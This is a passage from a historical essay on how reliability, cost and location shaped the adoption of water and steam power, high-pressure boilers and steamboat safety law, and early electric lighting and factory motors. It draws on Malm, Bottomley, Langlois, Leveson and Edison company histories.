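Steam usually cost cotton mills more than water power, so its independence of the weather does not fully explain why they adopted it. Malm cites an estimate that in 1840 steam cost a cotton mill £86 per horsepower and water £59. Water power was still plentiful. A study of eleven rivers in the textile districts found that mills in 1838 used only a small part of the available power, from 0.8 percent on the Dove to 7.2 percent on the Spodden. Malm concludes that mill owners paid more for steam because it gave them greater control over their workers.

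Part of this control was over where to build. The best waterfalls were often far from towns, so an owner who used one had to build houses, a shop and perhaps a chapel, and persuade people to come. Every worker who left was expensive to replace. This became a serious weakness after 1824, when Parliament made trade unions legal and a wave of strikes followed. The Ashworth brothers, who ran water mills near Bolton, dismissed the leaders of a strike in 1830 and had great difficulty finding new spinners. The Greg family bought two steam mills in towns in the mid-1820s and put most of its new investment into them. By 1832 one of them was larger than Quarry Bank, the family's water mill.

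Owners of water mills made up for dry weather by changing their workers' hours. They sent people home when the river was low and made them work up to two extra hours a day when it recovered. The Factory Act of 1833 restricted the hours of children and young people and allowed water mills only half an hour a day to make up for lost power. The Ten Hours Act of 1847 tightened the limits again. These laws made an irregular river more expensive for mill owners, so a steam engine could be less reliable and still compete with water power.

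The legal argument is persuasive for the later stages of the change, but it fits the timing of the earlier stages less well. Steam had overtaken water power in the cotton industry by the late 1830s, before the Ten Hours Act and only a few years after the first effective limits. Malm answers that the threat of legislation was enough to deter investors from water power. That is plausible, since owners of water mills told the 1833 inquiry that a ten-hour limit would ruin them, but they were also lobbying against the limit.

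A geographer's critique of Malm, *Intermittency, Location and Energy Transitions*, argues that steam in towns was more profitable than water power despite costing more, because factories there spent less on transport and had easier access to skilled workers and to firms that could supply or service them. Bottomley's evidence also suggests that location mattered, since a river may have plenty of unused power in total but none where a manufacturer wants it. Millers had occupied nearly every site within five miles of Birmingham by 1700, and Ipswich had run out of places for tidal mills by 1800. Each new waterwheel needed its own fall of water, but steam engines could stand side by side. In 1870 a fertilizer plant in Ipswich had engines of 193 horsepower, and the farm machinery maker next door had 500.

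Malm supplies the best test case. At Greenock, west of Glasgow, the engineer Robert Thom built reservoirs and channels that offered manufacturers cheap and fairly constant water power. In 1834, seven years after the scheme opened, about thirty of the waterfalls still had no tenants, while manufacturers kept building steam mills in Glasgow, where power cost nearly seven times as much. Thom explained that Glasgow was "the principal seat of trade in Scotland with a trained population". Glasgow's importance for trade fits the critique, but its trained population fits both sides, since employers could want trained workers for their skill or as replacements for strikers.

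Location clearly mattered a great deal to these manufacturers. The evidence doesn't show how much of its value came from discipline and how much from trade, and I doubt the owners could have said. Either way, reliability in the engineer's sense doesn't explain the empty sites at Greenock.

### How soon did steam matter?

Economic historians have disagreed about when steam power began to affect the economy. They usually measure its effect by social savings, the estimated extra cost of replacing a technology with the next best method. Nick von Tunzelmann calculated in 1978 that replacing all of Britain's stationary steam engines in 1800, mostly with water and wind, would have cost about 0.2 percent of national income. He based this on a count of 1,330 engines built in the eighteenth century. Later researchers have found about twice as many, but doubling his estimate would still leave it below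 half a percent.

*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) extended the calculation through the nineteenth century. Crafts estimated the savings from improvements in stationary engines at about 0.3 percent of national income for 1830–50 and 1.2 percent for 1850–70. They added only about 0.04 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker in the earlier period and 0.12 points in the later one. On this account, low-pressure engines used too much coal to spread far beyond mining and cotton, and steam power became widespread only with more efficient high-pressure engines.

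Bottomley objects to both the data and the method of earlier estimates, which relied on official reports by factory inspectors. The inspectors covered only textiles until 1860. In 1850 they recorded three engines in Suffolk, totalling 17 horsepower. Bottomley searched newspapers, tax records, trade directories and makers' registers, and found 66 engines with 697 horsepower. By 1870 the inspectors covered most kinds of manufacturing but still recorded only about a third of the steam power that Bottomley found in use in the county. Scaled up to the whole country, the Suffolk results imply about 3.3 million horsepower in 1870, 60 percent more than the earlier estimate of just under 2.1 million.

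They also give an earlier date for the take-off in steam's adoption, at least in Suffolk. The county had only 16 documented engines in 1837. Capacity then grew about 11 percent a year until 1870, doubling every six or seven years. High-pressure engines were not yet in wide industrial use when this growth began, and Bottomley links it to cheaper coal instead. Coastal ships were becoming more productive, Ipswich opened the country's largest wet dock in 1842, and coal prices in the county moved closer to those at the mine.

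The social savings method undervalues steam engines that made new services possible, because it assumes that water or wind could always have done the work at some extra cost. In many places they could not. When Bury St Edmunds, a Suffolk market town, wanted a piped water supply in 1858, its advisers ruled out water power because the river did not fall far enough. The next year the town installed a steam engine of only about eight horsepower. In 1869 London's water companies used 93 engines, which together had more than 10,000 horsepower, and no set of waterwheels along the local streams could have replaced them.

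Suffolk is a small base for a national estimate, however. It was a farming county with no mines and relatively expensive coal, and nobody had built a steam engine there before 1800. Evidence from Suffolk therefore can't show when steam use began to grow rapidly in Lancashire, where coal was already cheap. The national total assumes that inspectors missed the same proportion of factory steam power everywhere as they did in Suffolk. Bottomley thinks they probably missed more elsewhere, because Suffolk was one of only eight English counties with a supposedly complete return, but this is a guess.

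The horsepower figures are also partly estimates. Records give the power of only two-thirds of the engines, usually as "nominal" horsepower, which was based on cylinder size and understated the power of newer engines. Bottomley multiplied the nominal figure by 1.5 for engines built before 1850, by 2.5 for those of the 1850s and by 3.5 for those of the 1860s. This makes the growth curve steeper, but the effect seems modest, since smaller multipliers for the later engines reduce the 1870 total by only about a tenth. The census also leaves out portable engines, which were common on farms, and any engine that first appears in the records after 1870, which lowers its totals.

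### Regularity, fuel and location

National figures allow a rough check on the role of cost. Crafts's estimates of the yearly cost of steam power are for a Lancashire textile mill and are not adjusted for inflation. The horsepower figures are Kanefsky's earlier ones, so they are probably too low for steam in 1870. The 1830 horsepower figures are interpolated.

| Year | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower |
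|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | £20.40 | 35,000 | 120,000 |
| 1830 | £20.40 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| 1870 | £8.00 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 |

Between 1800 and 1830 steam power caught up with water power although its cost did not fall. Something other than cheaper power must have led new users to adopt steam, probably the growth of cotton spinning in towns. Rotary engines had become regular enough for that work by 1800, which made the growth possible but doesn't explain why manufacturers wanted to be in towns. After 1830 the cost of steam fell by 60 percent and steam power grew about thirteenfold, while water power grew by less than half. Cheaper steam probably mattered much more in this period.

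Early customers who rejected steam also gave fuel as a main reason. In 1786 the Robinson brothers installed the first rotary engine to drive cotton-spinning machinery, at Papplewick in Nottinghamshire. The engine worked, but they complained about the price of coal, gave the engine up because of its running costs, and went back to the river, with extra reservoirs. A woolen manufacturer who turned down Boulton and Watt in 1791 objected to the price of the engine and the amount of coal and water it would use, and chose a stream a mile from his house. Other customers worried that the engines were irregular and frail, which Malm counts among the firm's greatest obstacles.

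The evidence from Suffolk separates the effect of cheaper coal from that of smoother engines more clearly. Smoother engines probably did not cause the county's take-off in steam power, even though it came shortly after the best workshops had learned, by the mid-1830s, to make engines run as smoothly as waterwheels. Of the 66 engines at work in 1850, 20 were in flour mills, seven in breweries and five on land drainage, and only three were in silk mills. Millstones and drainage pumps do not need perfectly even motion. Cheaper coal is a much better explanation for these users, although Bottomley's census does not record breakdowns, so it cannot rule out that engines had also become more dependable.

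In the United States, steady speed and location both mattered to the adoption of steam power. George Corliss of Rhode Island patented a new steam engine in 1849. In an ordinary engine, the governor slowed the machine by narrowing the steam pipe, which wasted some of the pressure. Corliss's governor instead changed when the valves shut off the steam in each stroke, and the steam already in the cylinder kept expanding and pushing the piston. If an operator disconnected a group of looms, the valves closed earlier on the next stroke, so the engine kept almost the same speed and used less coal.

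In *A General-Purpose Technology at Work*, Rosenberg and Trajtenberg (2004) compare the locations of Corliss engines with those of waterwheels and conclude that the engine helped move American manufacturing into large cities in the late nineteenth century. With a Corliss engine, a textile mill could move away from the river and still have steady power. The same valves saved coal and kept the engine's speed steady, so this history cannot show whether fuel savings or steady speed mattered more to buyers.

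## High-pressure steam and exploding boilers

High-pressure steam engines spread along the rivers of the American West while their boilers were still exploding and killing about a hundred people a year. This is the strongest evidence from steam power against the claim that a technology must become reliable before people adopt it widely.

### Small engines, strong boilers

Watt's engines, like Newcomen's, used low-pressure steam and got most of their force from a vacuum. According to Francis Trevithick's *Life of Richard Trevithick*, each square inch of a Watt piston could lift only about 8.5 pounds of water. A high-pressure engine pushed the piston with steam at much higher pressure, then let the steam escape into the air. Francis's father Richard, a Cornish engineer, demonstrated one at Coalbrookdale in Shropshire in 1802. Local engineers said its cylinder, only seven inches across, could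 not possibly lift the water. At 50 pounds per square inch, its piston pushed with a force of about 1,900 pounds. A Watt engine would have needed a cylinder about 17 inches across to produce the same force.

The new engine also needed no condenser, air pump or supply of cold water, so it was cheap, and small and light enough to travel. In 1803 Richard Trevithick was building a locomotive that would weigh less than five tons, including its water.

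Oliver Evans designed a similar engine in the United States at almost the same time. In an 1805 text reproduced by The Hopkin Thomas Project, Evans argued that engineers could get any power they wanted by confining steam and heating it, as long as they made their boilers strong in proportion. This was harder than it sounded. The stress in the wall of a cylindrical boiler is

stress = pD / 2t

where *p* is the steam pressure, *D* is the boiler's diameter and *t* is the thickness of the wall. American steamboats commonly used boilers 42 inches across with plates a quarter of an inch thick. At a steam pressure of 110 pounds per square inch, the stress in those plates was about 9,200 pounds per square inch. Corrosion that ate away half the thickness doubled it.

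Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* is the best early collection of causes. Marten was chief engineer of a British boiler insurance company, and by 1866 he had found records of 1,046 explosions since 1800, which killed 4,076 people.

| Cause | Explosions |
|---|---|
| Worn or corroded plates and rivets | 145 |
| Excess pressure, often from a wedged or overloaded safety valve | 137 |
| Faulty construction or neglected repairs | 125 |
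| Collapse of an internal tube | 119 |
| Low water, mineral deposits or badly placed flames | 114 |
| Outside causes, such as lightning | 9 |
| Unknown | 397 |

A safety valve is a weighted lid that lifts to let out steam when the pressure gets too high. If an attendant overloaded it to get more power, it could stay shut at dangerous pressures. When the water ran low, the fire could overheat the exposed metal, as it had in Newcomen's boilers.

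Marten thought many of the recorded causes were wrong and knew the list missed most explosions at isolated collieries. But the known causes are so evenly divided that no single remedy could have solved the problem. If engineers had eliminated corrosion, more than three-quarters of the explosions with a known cause would still have happened.

Marten also explained why a small tear in a boiler could wreck a building. The water in a high-pressure boiler is far hotter than its boiling point in the open air. When the wall tears, the pressure drops and much of the water turns to steam at once, which rips the boiler apart and throws the pieces.

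### Watt, Trevithick and the Greenwich explosion

Watt opposed high-pressure steam because he thought the risk of explosion was unacceptable. An accident in 1803 gave him an example. Trevithick's firm had sold an engine to the builders of a tide mill at Greenwich, near London, to pump water out of the works. The boiler was a cast-iron globe six feet across, and the fire touched it directly. *Trevithick boiler explosion East Greenwich* (2024), a local historian's account, reports that the boiler became red hot on Sunday, September 4, and that some of the joints burned out, but the builders kept using it.

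The following Thursday, the boy who looked after the engine went off to catch eels and left the safety valve fastened down. A laborer noticed that the engine was running too fast and stopped it without freeing the valve, which left the steam no way out. The explosion killed three men on the spot and fatally injured a fourth. It also threw a piece of iron, weighing about 560 pounds, more than 125 yards. *The Times* added in its report that Watt's engines would not explode in this way.

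Trevithick complained that Boulton and Watt were spreading false accounts of the accident, but he also changed his design. He promised to fit two safety valves and a pressure gauge that would release steam if the valves stuck, and never again to let the fire touch cast iron. In the same letter, which Francis Trevithick printed, he told a friend that no customer had stopped an engine because of the explosion and that buyers had ordered more than 700 horsepower. He had an interest in sounding confident, but the orders suggest that the four deaths did little to deter ironmasters who wanted cheap power.

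Economists disagree about whether Watt had already used his patent to delay the high-pressure engine. In Mises Daily, Michele Boldrin and David Levine argue that he did. Engines' fuel efficiency rose only slightly while the patent lasted, then about fivefold between 1810 and 1835. Bottomley (2021) notes in *Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay the industrial revolution?* that writers often use the case as the classic example of a blocking patent.

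Selgin and Turner (2011), in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded*, accept that high-pressure engines came only after Watt's patent expired in 1800. They attribute the delay to other causes, including a widespread belief that such engines were too risky. Their view gets some support from the United States, where the British patent did not bind Evans, yet his engine appeared no earlier than Trevithick's. This evidence is weak because the United States had far fewer engine builders. British inventors also had some reason to fear a lawsuit, since Watt's patent claimed an engine driven by steam pressure alone.

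After his patent expired in 1800, Watt could oppose high-pressure steam only by persuasion. Leveson (1992), in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, concludes that his campaign and some well-publicized accidents slowed the adoption of high-pressure steam in England. If so, fear of failure did hold the technology back there, although British buyers also had less reason to switch because coal was cheap and many low-pressure engines were already in use.

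Contemporaries were not sure that high-pressure boilers were more dangerous than low-pressure ones. One witness quoted in *Steam Navigation* had never heard of a serious explosion in a low-pressure boiler, but one of these boilers had exploded at a Cornish mine in 1811 and scalded three men to death. By 1832, low-pressure boilers had caused more injuries in the United States than high-pressure ones. Neither comparison accounts for how many boilers of each kind were in use.

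### Steamboats on the western rivers

Robert Fulton started the first commercially successful steamboat service on the Hudson River in 1807. Boats on the Mississippi and Ohio mostly used high-pressure engines, which suited a region with plenty of firewood but little capital and few skilled mechanics. Owners kept building these boats even though they did not last long. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* cites a calculation that by 1826, explosions, fires, snags and other accidents had sunk or destroyed 41 percent of all the steamboats ever built.

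*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) compares explosions and deaths on the western rivers with estimates of traffic. The table combines the paper's yearly figures into periods divided by the federal safety laws of 1838 and 1852. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member carried one mile.

| Period | Million person-miles a year | Deaths a year | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
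|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 90 | 18 | 38 | 196 |
| 1830–38 | 343 | 94 | 24 | 275 |
| 1839–52 | 1,205 | 111 | 9 | 92 |
| 1853–60 | 2,594 | 72 | 2 | 28 |

Steamboat traffic in 1838 was almost twelve times its 1825 level, but traveling a given distance was no safer. There were fewer explosions for the amount of traffic, but the boats were larger and more crowded, so each explosion killed more people. By 1852 traffic had grown about fortyfold and travel was safer, but more people were dying each year because so many more were traveling.

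The national death toll is less certain. The Commissioner of Patents counted 2,562 deaths in 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848, while a later historian put the toll at about 3,270.

The risk to an individual passenger was still small. At the 1830–38 rate, a passenger travelling 1,000 miles had about a 1 in 3,600 chance of dying in a boiler explosion. Langlois and colleagues report that stagecoaches and ocean-going ships were probably considerably more dangerous, so a steamboat could be unsafe by later standards and still be safer than these alternatives. Steamboats are a clear counterexample to the idea that a technology must become safe before it spreads. They are weaker evidence against the idea that it must first become reliable, since nearly all journeys ended without an explosion.

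### The Franklin Institute's experiments

Most steamboat boiler explosions happened at or near a landing. The pumps that fed the boilers with water ran off the same shaft as the paddle wheels, so they stopped when the boat did. Crews kept the fires burning to save time, the water boiled away, and the exposed metal overheated. Boatmen knew that low water and explosions went together, but they did not know why. One popular theory was that water split into hydrogen and oxygen inside the boiler and the gas exploded. Trevithick had asked his friend whether gas could also have burst the engine at Greenwich.

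In February 1830 a boiler on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis and killed perhaps 60 people. The Treasury then paid for experiments at the Franklin Institute, a society for the mechanical arts in Philadelphia. This was the first federal grant for private research.

The investigators built a large iron boiler and a small glass one that they could see into. They found no sign that water split into explosive gas. They also tested the belief that cold water sprayed into an overheated boiler flashed into steam and burst it. The pressure fell when they added water, and fell further when they added more. They slowly raised the pressure in test boilers at a quarry outside the city until the boilers exploded, which disproved the common view that only a sudden surge could burst a boiler.

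The investigators also tested a safety device that French law required on boilers, a plug made of an alloy that would melt and release the steam if the boiler got too hot. They found that steam pressure squeezed some of the metals out of the alloy, so the plug no longer melted at the right temperature. They solved this by enclosing the alloy in a tube.

The Institute reported its results in 1836 and 1837 but printed only 500 separate copies of the report on explosions. Few people on the rivers heard of it. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts from the old one. Even so, in 1866 an English jury still blamed an explosion on gas from decomposed steam, although the cause appears to have been a weak spot around the boiler's manhole.

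### The laws of 1838 and 1852

In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed at least 150 people. Congress responded in July with *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives* of steamboat passengers. The act required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months but did not specify any test. The owner paid the inspector five dollars each time, so an inspector who found too many faults risked losing business. Crew members whose negligence killed someone could get up to ten years in prison, and courts had to presume negligence after an explosion unless the owner proved otherwise.

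Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect of this law. Injured passengers and bereaved families rarely sued, partly because many boat owners had too little money to pay damages.

In August 1852 the U.S. Congress passed a much stronger law. Once a year, inspectors now had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times the permitted working pressure. Water hardly expands when the pressure drops, so a weak boiler would leak or split during this test without exploding. The law limited new boilers of the common 42-inch type to a working pressure of 110 pounds per square inch. Boilermakers had to use iron plates stamped with the maker's name and the quality of the metal, and every boat had to have a way to feed water to its boilers while it was stopped.

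The law also required engineers to hold a license, which inspectors could revoke. Inspectors could put one safety valve out of the crew's reach. Anyone who deliberately overloaded a valve faced a fine of $200 and up to 18 months in prison.

Explosions fell sharply. After allowing for the earlier trend, the age of the boats and crowding, Langlois and colleagues estimate that the rate of explosions from 1853 to 1860 was about 65 percent lower than it would have been without the law. A second statistical method gives about 80 percent. The law was probably not the only cause. Glass water gauges, stronger boiler ends and independent feed pumps came into wide use in the years just before it, and the 1849 report also appeared in those years. But when the economists tested for a drop starting in 1848 or 1850 instead, they found no significant one.

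### Inspection, insurance and codes

The 1852 law covered only passenger steamboats, not locomotives or factory boilers. Britain had no effective law at first either. In 1817 a parliamentary committee recommended that boilers be made of wrought iron, tested, and fitted with two safety valves, but Parliament did not act.

Private firms took over some of the work. After a disastrous explosion in 1854, steam users in Manchester formed an association to inspect one another's boilers, and in 1859 a British company began to combine inspection with insurance. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* dates the first such American company, the Hartford, to 1866. Insurers had to pay for explosions, so they had a direct interest in finding defective boilers before they exploded. About half of the premiums went to inspection. In 1915 inspectors found almost 179,000 defects, about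 22,000 of them dangerous.

Insurance did not reach everyone. The Hartford's records, in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, show 170 explosions in the United States in 1880, which killed 259 people. Sawmills and other woodworking shops had 47 of them, more than any other group. Fitch blamed the high accident rate in such mills partly on poor care of the boilers.

By 1905 boiler explosions killed only 14 people a year in Britain and 383 in the United States, according to Leveson's paper, which IEEE PSES reprinted in its *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). The United States had about twice as many people, so its death rate was roughly 14 times as high. But 1905 was an unusually bad year in the United States. The *List of boiler explosions* includes 58 deaths at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and 66 on the warship *Bennington*. Without those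 two disasters, the American death rate would still have been about nine times the British one.

Leveson attributes Britain's low figure to high standards of design, manufacture and operation, which the country began to enforce late in the nineteenth century. Fitch blamed the American habit of hurrying and the speed of industrial growth. The totals do not show how many boilers each country had or how hard people worked them, so they are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. American industry had depended on steam for decades by the time the American Society of Mechanical Engineers drew up a uniform boiler code, which gave states and manufacturers a common set of rules.

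### Who bore the loss

Owners adopted dangerous boilers partly because other people suffered most of the harm. The 233 explosions in the Patent Commissioner's count destroyed a little over $3 million of property, or about $13,000 per explosion. They killed an average of 11 people each, and those deaths usually cost the owner little. When an experimental locomotive exploded in County Durham in 1815, most of the dead were sightseers, according to Wikipedia's *Philadelphia (UK) boiler explosion 1815*.

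Under the threshold formula, an owner who loses 40 from each failure needs a machine that is 90 percent reliable. If each failure also makes other people lose 950, the threshold for society as a whole is 99.5 percent. The owner will therefore use a machine that works 95 percent of the time, even though it does more harm than good overall. Compensation laws and fines are meant to close the gap between the two thresholds by making the owner pay for more of the damage. Compulsory tests are meant to keep the worst machines out of use.

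Passengers could refuse to board dangerous boats, but it was hard for them to know which boats were dangerous. Senator Thomas Hart Benton, who helped to defeat a safety bill, said he had never been in a steamboat accident and always asked before boarding whether the machinery was in good order. But a passenger had no way to check the answer, and even the engineer might not have known, since some engineers had trained for only three months.

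The rapid adoption of steamboats is poor evidence that they were safe enough, because the people who decided to use them did not bear the whole loss. The country may still have been right not to wait for safer boilers. Steamboats replaced slower and often more dangerous ways to travel, so their benefits may well have outweighed all the expense and harm, including the deaths.

### Boilers and software

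Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist, used this history as a warning about software that controls dangerous equipment. She presented the comparison at a conference in 1992 and published another version in the magazine *Computer* (1994). She argued that engines had improved faster than boilers, just as computer hardware was improving faster than methods for writing software. In both cases engineers added safety devices before they understood the failures, then blamed operators when the devices did not work.

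Unlike Watt, who had wanted to keep high-pressure steam out of use, Leveson did not want to ban computers from dangerous work. She recommended simple designs, with safety devices that do not depend on the software. The makers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had instead removed the usual hardware safeguards and relied on software checks. Between 1985 and 1987 the machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the makers then put hardware safeguards back. Leveson also called for experiments to find out which programming methods prevent errors, and for minimum standards of competence for people who write safety-critical software.

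The comparison between boilers and software is weakest on physical wear. Corrosion and worn-out plates were the largest known cause of explosions in Marten's records, and a yearly pressure test could catch them. Software does not wear out physically. Its faults are usually present from the start or introduced by a later change, and they cause trouble when the program runs under conditions the programmers did not expect.

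There is also no simple way to test software with a safety margin, as there is with a boiler. A boiler that holds 165 pounds per square inch in the morning will almost certainly hold 110 that afternoon, but a program that handles one input correctly can fail on another that looks nearly the same. Spares also help less with software. Leveson describes experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, and the results cast doubt on the assumption that the programs would fail independently.

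Leveson also follows an older account in which self-regulation failed until Congress stepped in, but the rate of explosions on the western rivers had already fallen by about three-quarters before the 1852 law took effect. Public pressure may also work differently for software. In *A Fire Code for Software?*, Jones (2018) pointed out in response to Leveson that deaths from software go unnoticed when they do not happen all at once. Congress acted on boilers in 1838 only after the explosion of the steamboat *Moselle* killed many people at once.

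## Electric power from the first stations to the factory motor, 1880–1930

New York's first public power station ran with few long stoppages from the day it opened in 1882, but electric motors did not supply most of the driving power in American factories until about 1919. Poor reliability therefore explains little of the delay, unless factories needed a much steadier supply than the station's first customers did. Those customers mostly bought electricity for lighting, and an hour's outage cost them far less than it would have cost a mill owner.

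### The first station

Thomas Edison's station stood at 257 Pearl Street in lower Manhattan. Boilers supplied steam to high-speed engines, each turning a dynamo, a machine that converts rotation into electric current. Copper conductors under the streets carried the current to lamps in nearby offices, shops and newspaper buildings. On its first day, September 4, 1882, the station had about 85 customers with 400 lamps (Sulzberger 2010, *Thomas Edison's 1882 Pearl Street Generating Station*).

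The early lamps burned out quickly. Each gave light by heating a thin carbon filament, which eventually broke. *Forty Years of Edison Service* (Martin, 1922), the New York company's own history, reports that the average lamp lasted 400 hours one January, 914 hours that November and 1,347 hours a year later. Martin does not give the year, but it was probably 1883 or 1884. An office that lit 50 lamps at a time would have lost one for every eight hours of lighting at first, and one for every 27 hours later.

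Edison wired the lamps in parallel, so that each had its own path between the two conductors and the rest stayed lit when one failed. Arc lamps, the glaring lights then used in streets and large halls, usually ran in series, with the same current passing through every lamp. A break anywhere in that circuit could darken all of them. If fifty lamps on a simple series circuit each had a 99 percent chance of lasting the evening, the chance that all fifty would last was only 61 percent.

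The dynamos caused more alarming trouble. Edison opened the station with only one running, and waited for a Sunday, when the offices were closed, to connect a second to the same circuit. Harper Brothers' *Thomas Alva Edison* (1929), a biography that Martin helped to write, describes how one engine almost stopped while the other raced to about 1,000 revolutions a minute, nearly three times its normal speed, and then they changed places. The current from one dynamo was driving the other as a motor. Most of the onlookers ran, and Edison and a colleague shut the throttles by hand.

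Edison connected the engines' governors with a stiff shaft to keep them in step, but he considered this a stopgap and soon ordered engines of a different make. One of his engineers thought that vibration from the station's iron floor had upset the original governors. Engines of the original make had run together without trouble on a solid foundation in Milan, though their governors also had dampers. By early December the station was running up to three dynamos at once, and Edison recalled that one of the new engines ran for more than a year before it stopped.

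### How often the lights went out

Many accounts repeat the claim that Pearl Street ran until a fire in January 1890 with only one interruption, which lasted three hours. Sulzberger and Chase both do so without naming a source. Chase's account, in *In The Trenches*, part of an old popular encyclopedia, dates the interruption to 1883.

The earliest evidence comes from people with an interest in the company. In December 1882 its president, S. B. Eaton, wrote in answer to a critic in the New York *Sun* that the station had run for three months "without stopping a moment, day or night". In AEIC's *Edisonia* (1904), a history from the association of Edison lighting companies, the station's first electrician recalled the fire as the only serious interruption. The Edison Papers, a scholarly edition of Edison's documents, confirms that the station operated from September 1882 until the fire but does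 not count its outages. The US Census Bureau's *History and the Census* deals only with the fire.

| Account | Stoppages before the fire | Stoppage after the fire |
|---|---|---|
| Eaton's letter, 1882 | None in the first three months | – |
| AEIC | None serious | "Serious", with no length given |
| Harper Brothers | "Insignificant" | A few days |
| Martin | One of several hours | Short, with no length given |
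| Chase | One of three hours | Less than half a day |
| Sulzberger | One of three hours | 11 days |
| Census Bureau | – | 11 days |

In Martin's account, the stoppage before the fire began with the fuses, metal strips that melt and break the circuit when the current is too high. The staff had tested them in the open air, but heat built up in the cramped boxes under the street, and they melted at half the intended current or less. When one blew near Wall Street, the rest followed within minutes and the whole network went dark. Two engineers connected a pair of spare cables and got the lamps to glow a dull red. The directors insisted on full power, which blew out the spares too. Men then had to replace every fuse in pouring rain. Martin gives no date, but the stoppage seems to have happened in 1883, so it may be the famous three-hour interruption.

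Martin still calls the fire the only serious interference with service in forty years. Company writers could evidently leave a blackout of several hours out of their count of serious interruptions. They also counted stoppages of the whole station, not of each customer's supply. On the first night Edison warned *The New York Times* that he might have to cut off its neighborhood the next day to prop up some pipes. Another time, the company shut down several junction boxes because current leaking into the street was giving horses violent shocks.

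The accounts of the fire may be compatible. A second station had opened in Liberty Street in 1886 with a capacity of 2,000 lamps, according to Chest of Books' *Early Growth*, while Pearl Street could supply more than 11,000. If Liberty Street's capacity had not grown much by 1890, it could have restored power to some customers the same day and left others waiting.

If the station lost only three hours before the fire, its availability until then was 99.995 percent. Adding 11 days for the fire lowers that to 99.6 percent. Both numbers are uncertain because none of these accounts cites a log of stoppages. Long failures of the whole station were probably rare, though. Newspapers were among its first customers and would have noticed them, and the station grew from 59 customers in October 1882 to 455 eleven months later.

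### Spare dynamos and gas lamps

The station had many safeguards against interruptions. It had room for six dynamos and at first needed no more than three at a time. A bank of 1,000 lamps on the top floor let the staff test a dynamo before connecting it to customers. Coal bunkers and water tanks held reserves in case deliveries failed. Underground conductors were safe from the storms that often brought down telegraph wires, and current could reach most points in the network by more than one route. Edison companies later added large storage batteries, which could carry the load for a while if a dynamo stopped.

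Some of these spares were not fully independent. The fuses failed together because they all had the same fault. The dynamos stood side by side in two adjoining buildings, and the fire destroyed all but No. 9.

Most customers also had a backup, because they already had gas. At *The New York Times*, electricians hung the new lamps from the gas fixtures, and a clerk could light the gas if the current failed. Few customers seem to have needed to do this. Edison wrote that nobody in the district used gas where his lamps were in place, in a letter quoted in the editors' notes to the Edison Papers' *Edison's Illuminators*, a newspaper report of the opening.

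Edison also made the light cheap to try. The company charged nothing for current until early 1883, and customers who decided against the light did not have to pay for the wiring. Edison feared that early stoppages would make people distrust the supply. Free current reduced the running cost in the threshold formula to zero, and the gas fixtures kept the loss from a failure small. In the earlier example, where a job is worth 10 and the old method yields 4, a free light is worth using if it works about 45 percent of the time and each failure loses only 1.

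Large users could run their own generators instead of depending on the station. Edison had sold a small generating plant to a New York printing firm in January 1881, more than a year before Pearl Street opened. The *New York Herald* lit its building with its own two dynamos, then joined the public network in the spring of 1883. The publisher had ordered the private plant to stop, for reasons that the Edison Papers' editors could not discover, so the switch does not necessarily show confidence in the network.

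### Why light came before power

Pearl Street connected its first motor in 1884, but stations sold very little power for driving machinery in their first decade. Martin reports that the power stations of New York State earned about $4.2 million in 1890, and only 2.5 percent of it came from motors. By 1902 the share from motors had risen to 14 percent.

Distance was one obstacle. A wire wastes power as heat, and the loss depends on the voltage:

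power lost = P²R / V²

Here *P* is the power sent, *R* is the resistance of the wire and *V* is the voltage. Doubling the voltage cuts the loss to a quarter. Edison supplied current at about 110 volts, which was low enough for his lamps but wasted too much power over long distances. His stations could therefore serve only small, crowded districts, and a factory two miles away could not buy their current no matter how reliable it was.

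From the mid-1880s, alternating current removed this limit. A transformer could raise its voltage for transmission, and another could lower it for the customer. One large plant could then supply a whole region, but companies needed decades to build the plants and lines.

Motors spread sooner in a dense city than in the country as a whole. The motors on the New York Edison company's lines had a combined capacity of about 3,800 horsepower after the first ten years, 62,000 in 1902 and 393,000 in 1912. These totals include elevators and fans as well as factory machines, so they do not show when the city's manufacturers gave up steam.

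### Three ways to drive a factory

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a main shaft that usually ran along the ceiling. Belts carried the motion to smaller shafts and from there to each machine. The engine had to turn all the shafts even when only a few machines were working, and the owner often had to stop the whole factory to alter one department.

At first, electric motors changed this arrangement only in part. Under group drive, each motor turned a short shaft that served a group of machines, so the factory kept much of its old equipment and layout. Unit drive later gave each machine its own motor, which eliminated the need for the shafts.

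| Type of drive | A failed engine or motor stops | The whole factory also stops if |
|---|---|---|
| One steam engine | Every machine | The main shaft breaks |
| One motor per group | One group | The current fails |
| One motor per machine | One machine | The current fails |

With unit drive, each breakdown stops fewer machines, but the total time lost doesn't necessarily fall. Suppose a factory has 100 machines, and every engine or motor works 99 percent of the time. Leaving aside failures of the shafts and the current, an average of 99 machines can run under any of the three arrangements. A single steam engine leaves the whole factory idle 1 percent of the time, while with 100 motors about one machine is idle at any moment. Having one machine idle is a great improvement if the machines are looms working side by side, since a spare loom can take over.

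Unit drive is much worse if the work has to pass through all 100 machines in turn. The chance that every machine can run is 99 percent with one engine, 90 percent with ten group motors and 37 percent with 100 separate motors. To run such a line on unit drive, a manufacturer needed much better motors or buffer stocks of half-finished goods between the machines.

Some evidence suggests that the electrical machines were durable. The AEIC history reported in 1904 that a number of Edison's early dynamos were still in service, with only their bearing linings and brushes replaced. A direct-current motor is much the same machine run in reverse, as Edison found out that Sunday at Pearl Street. But the dynamos' survival doesn't show how many others had failed or how often the surviving ones had stopped.

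### The surge of the 1920s

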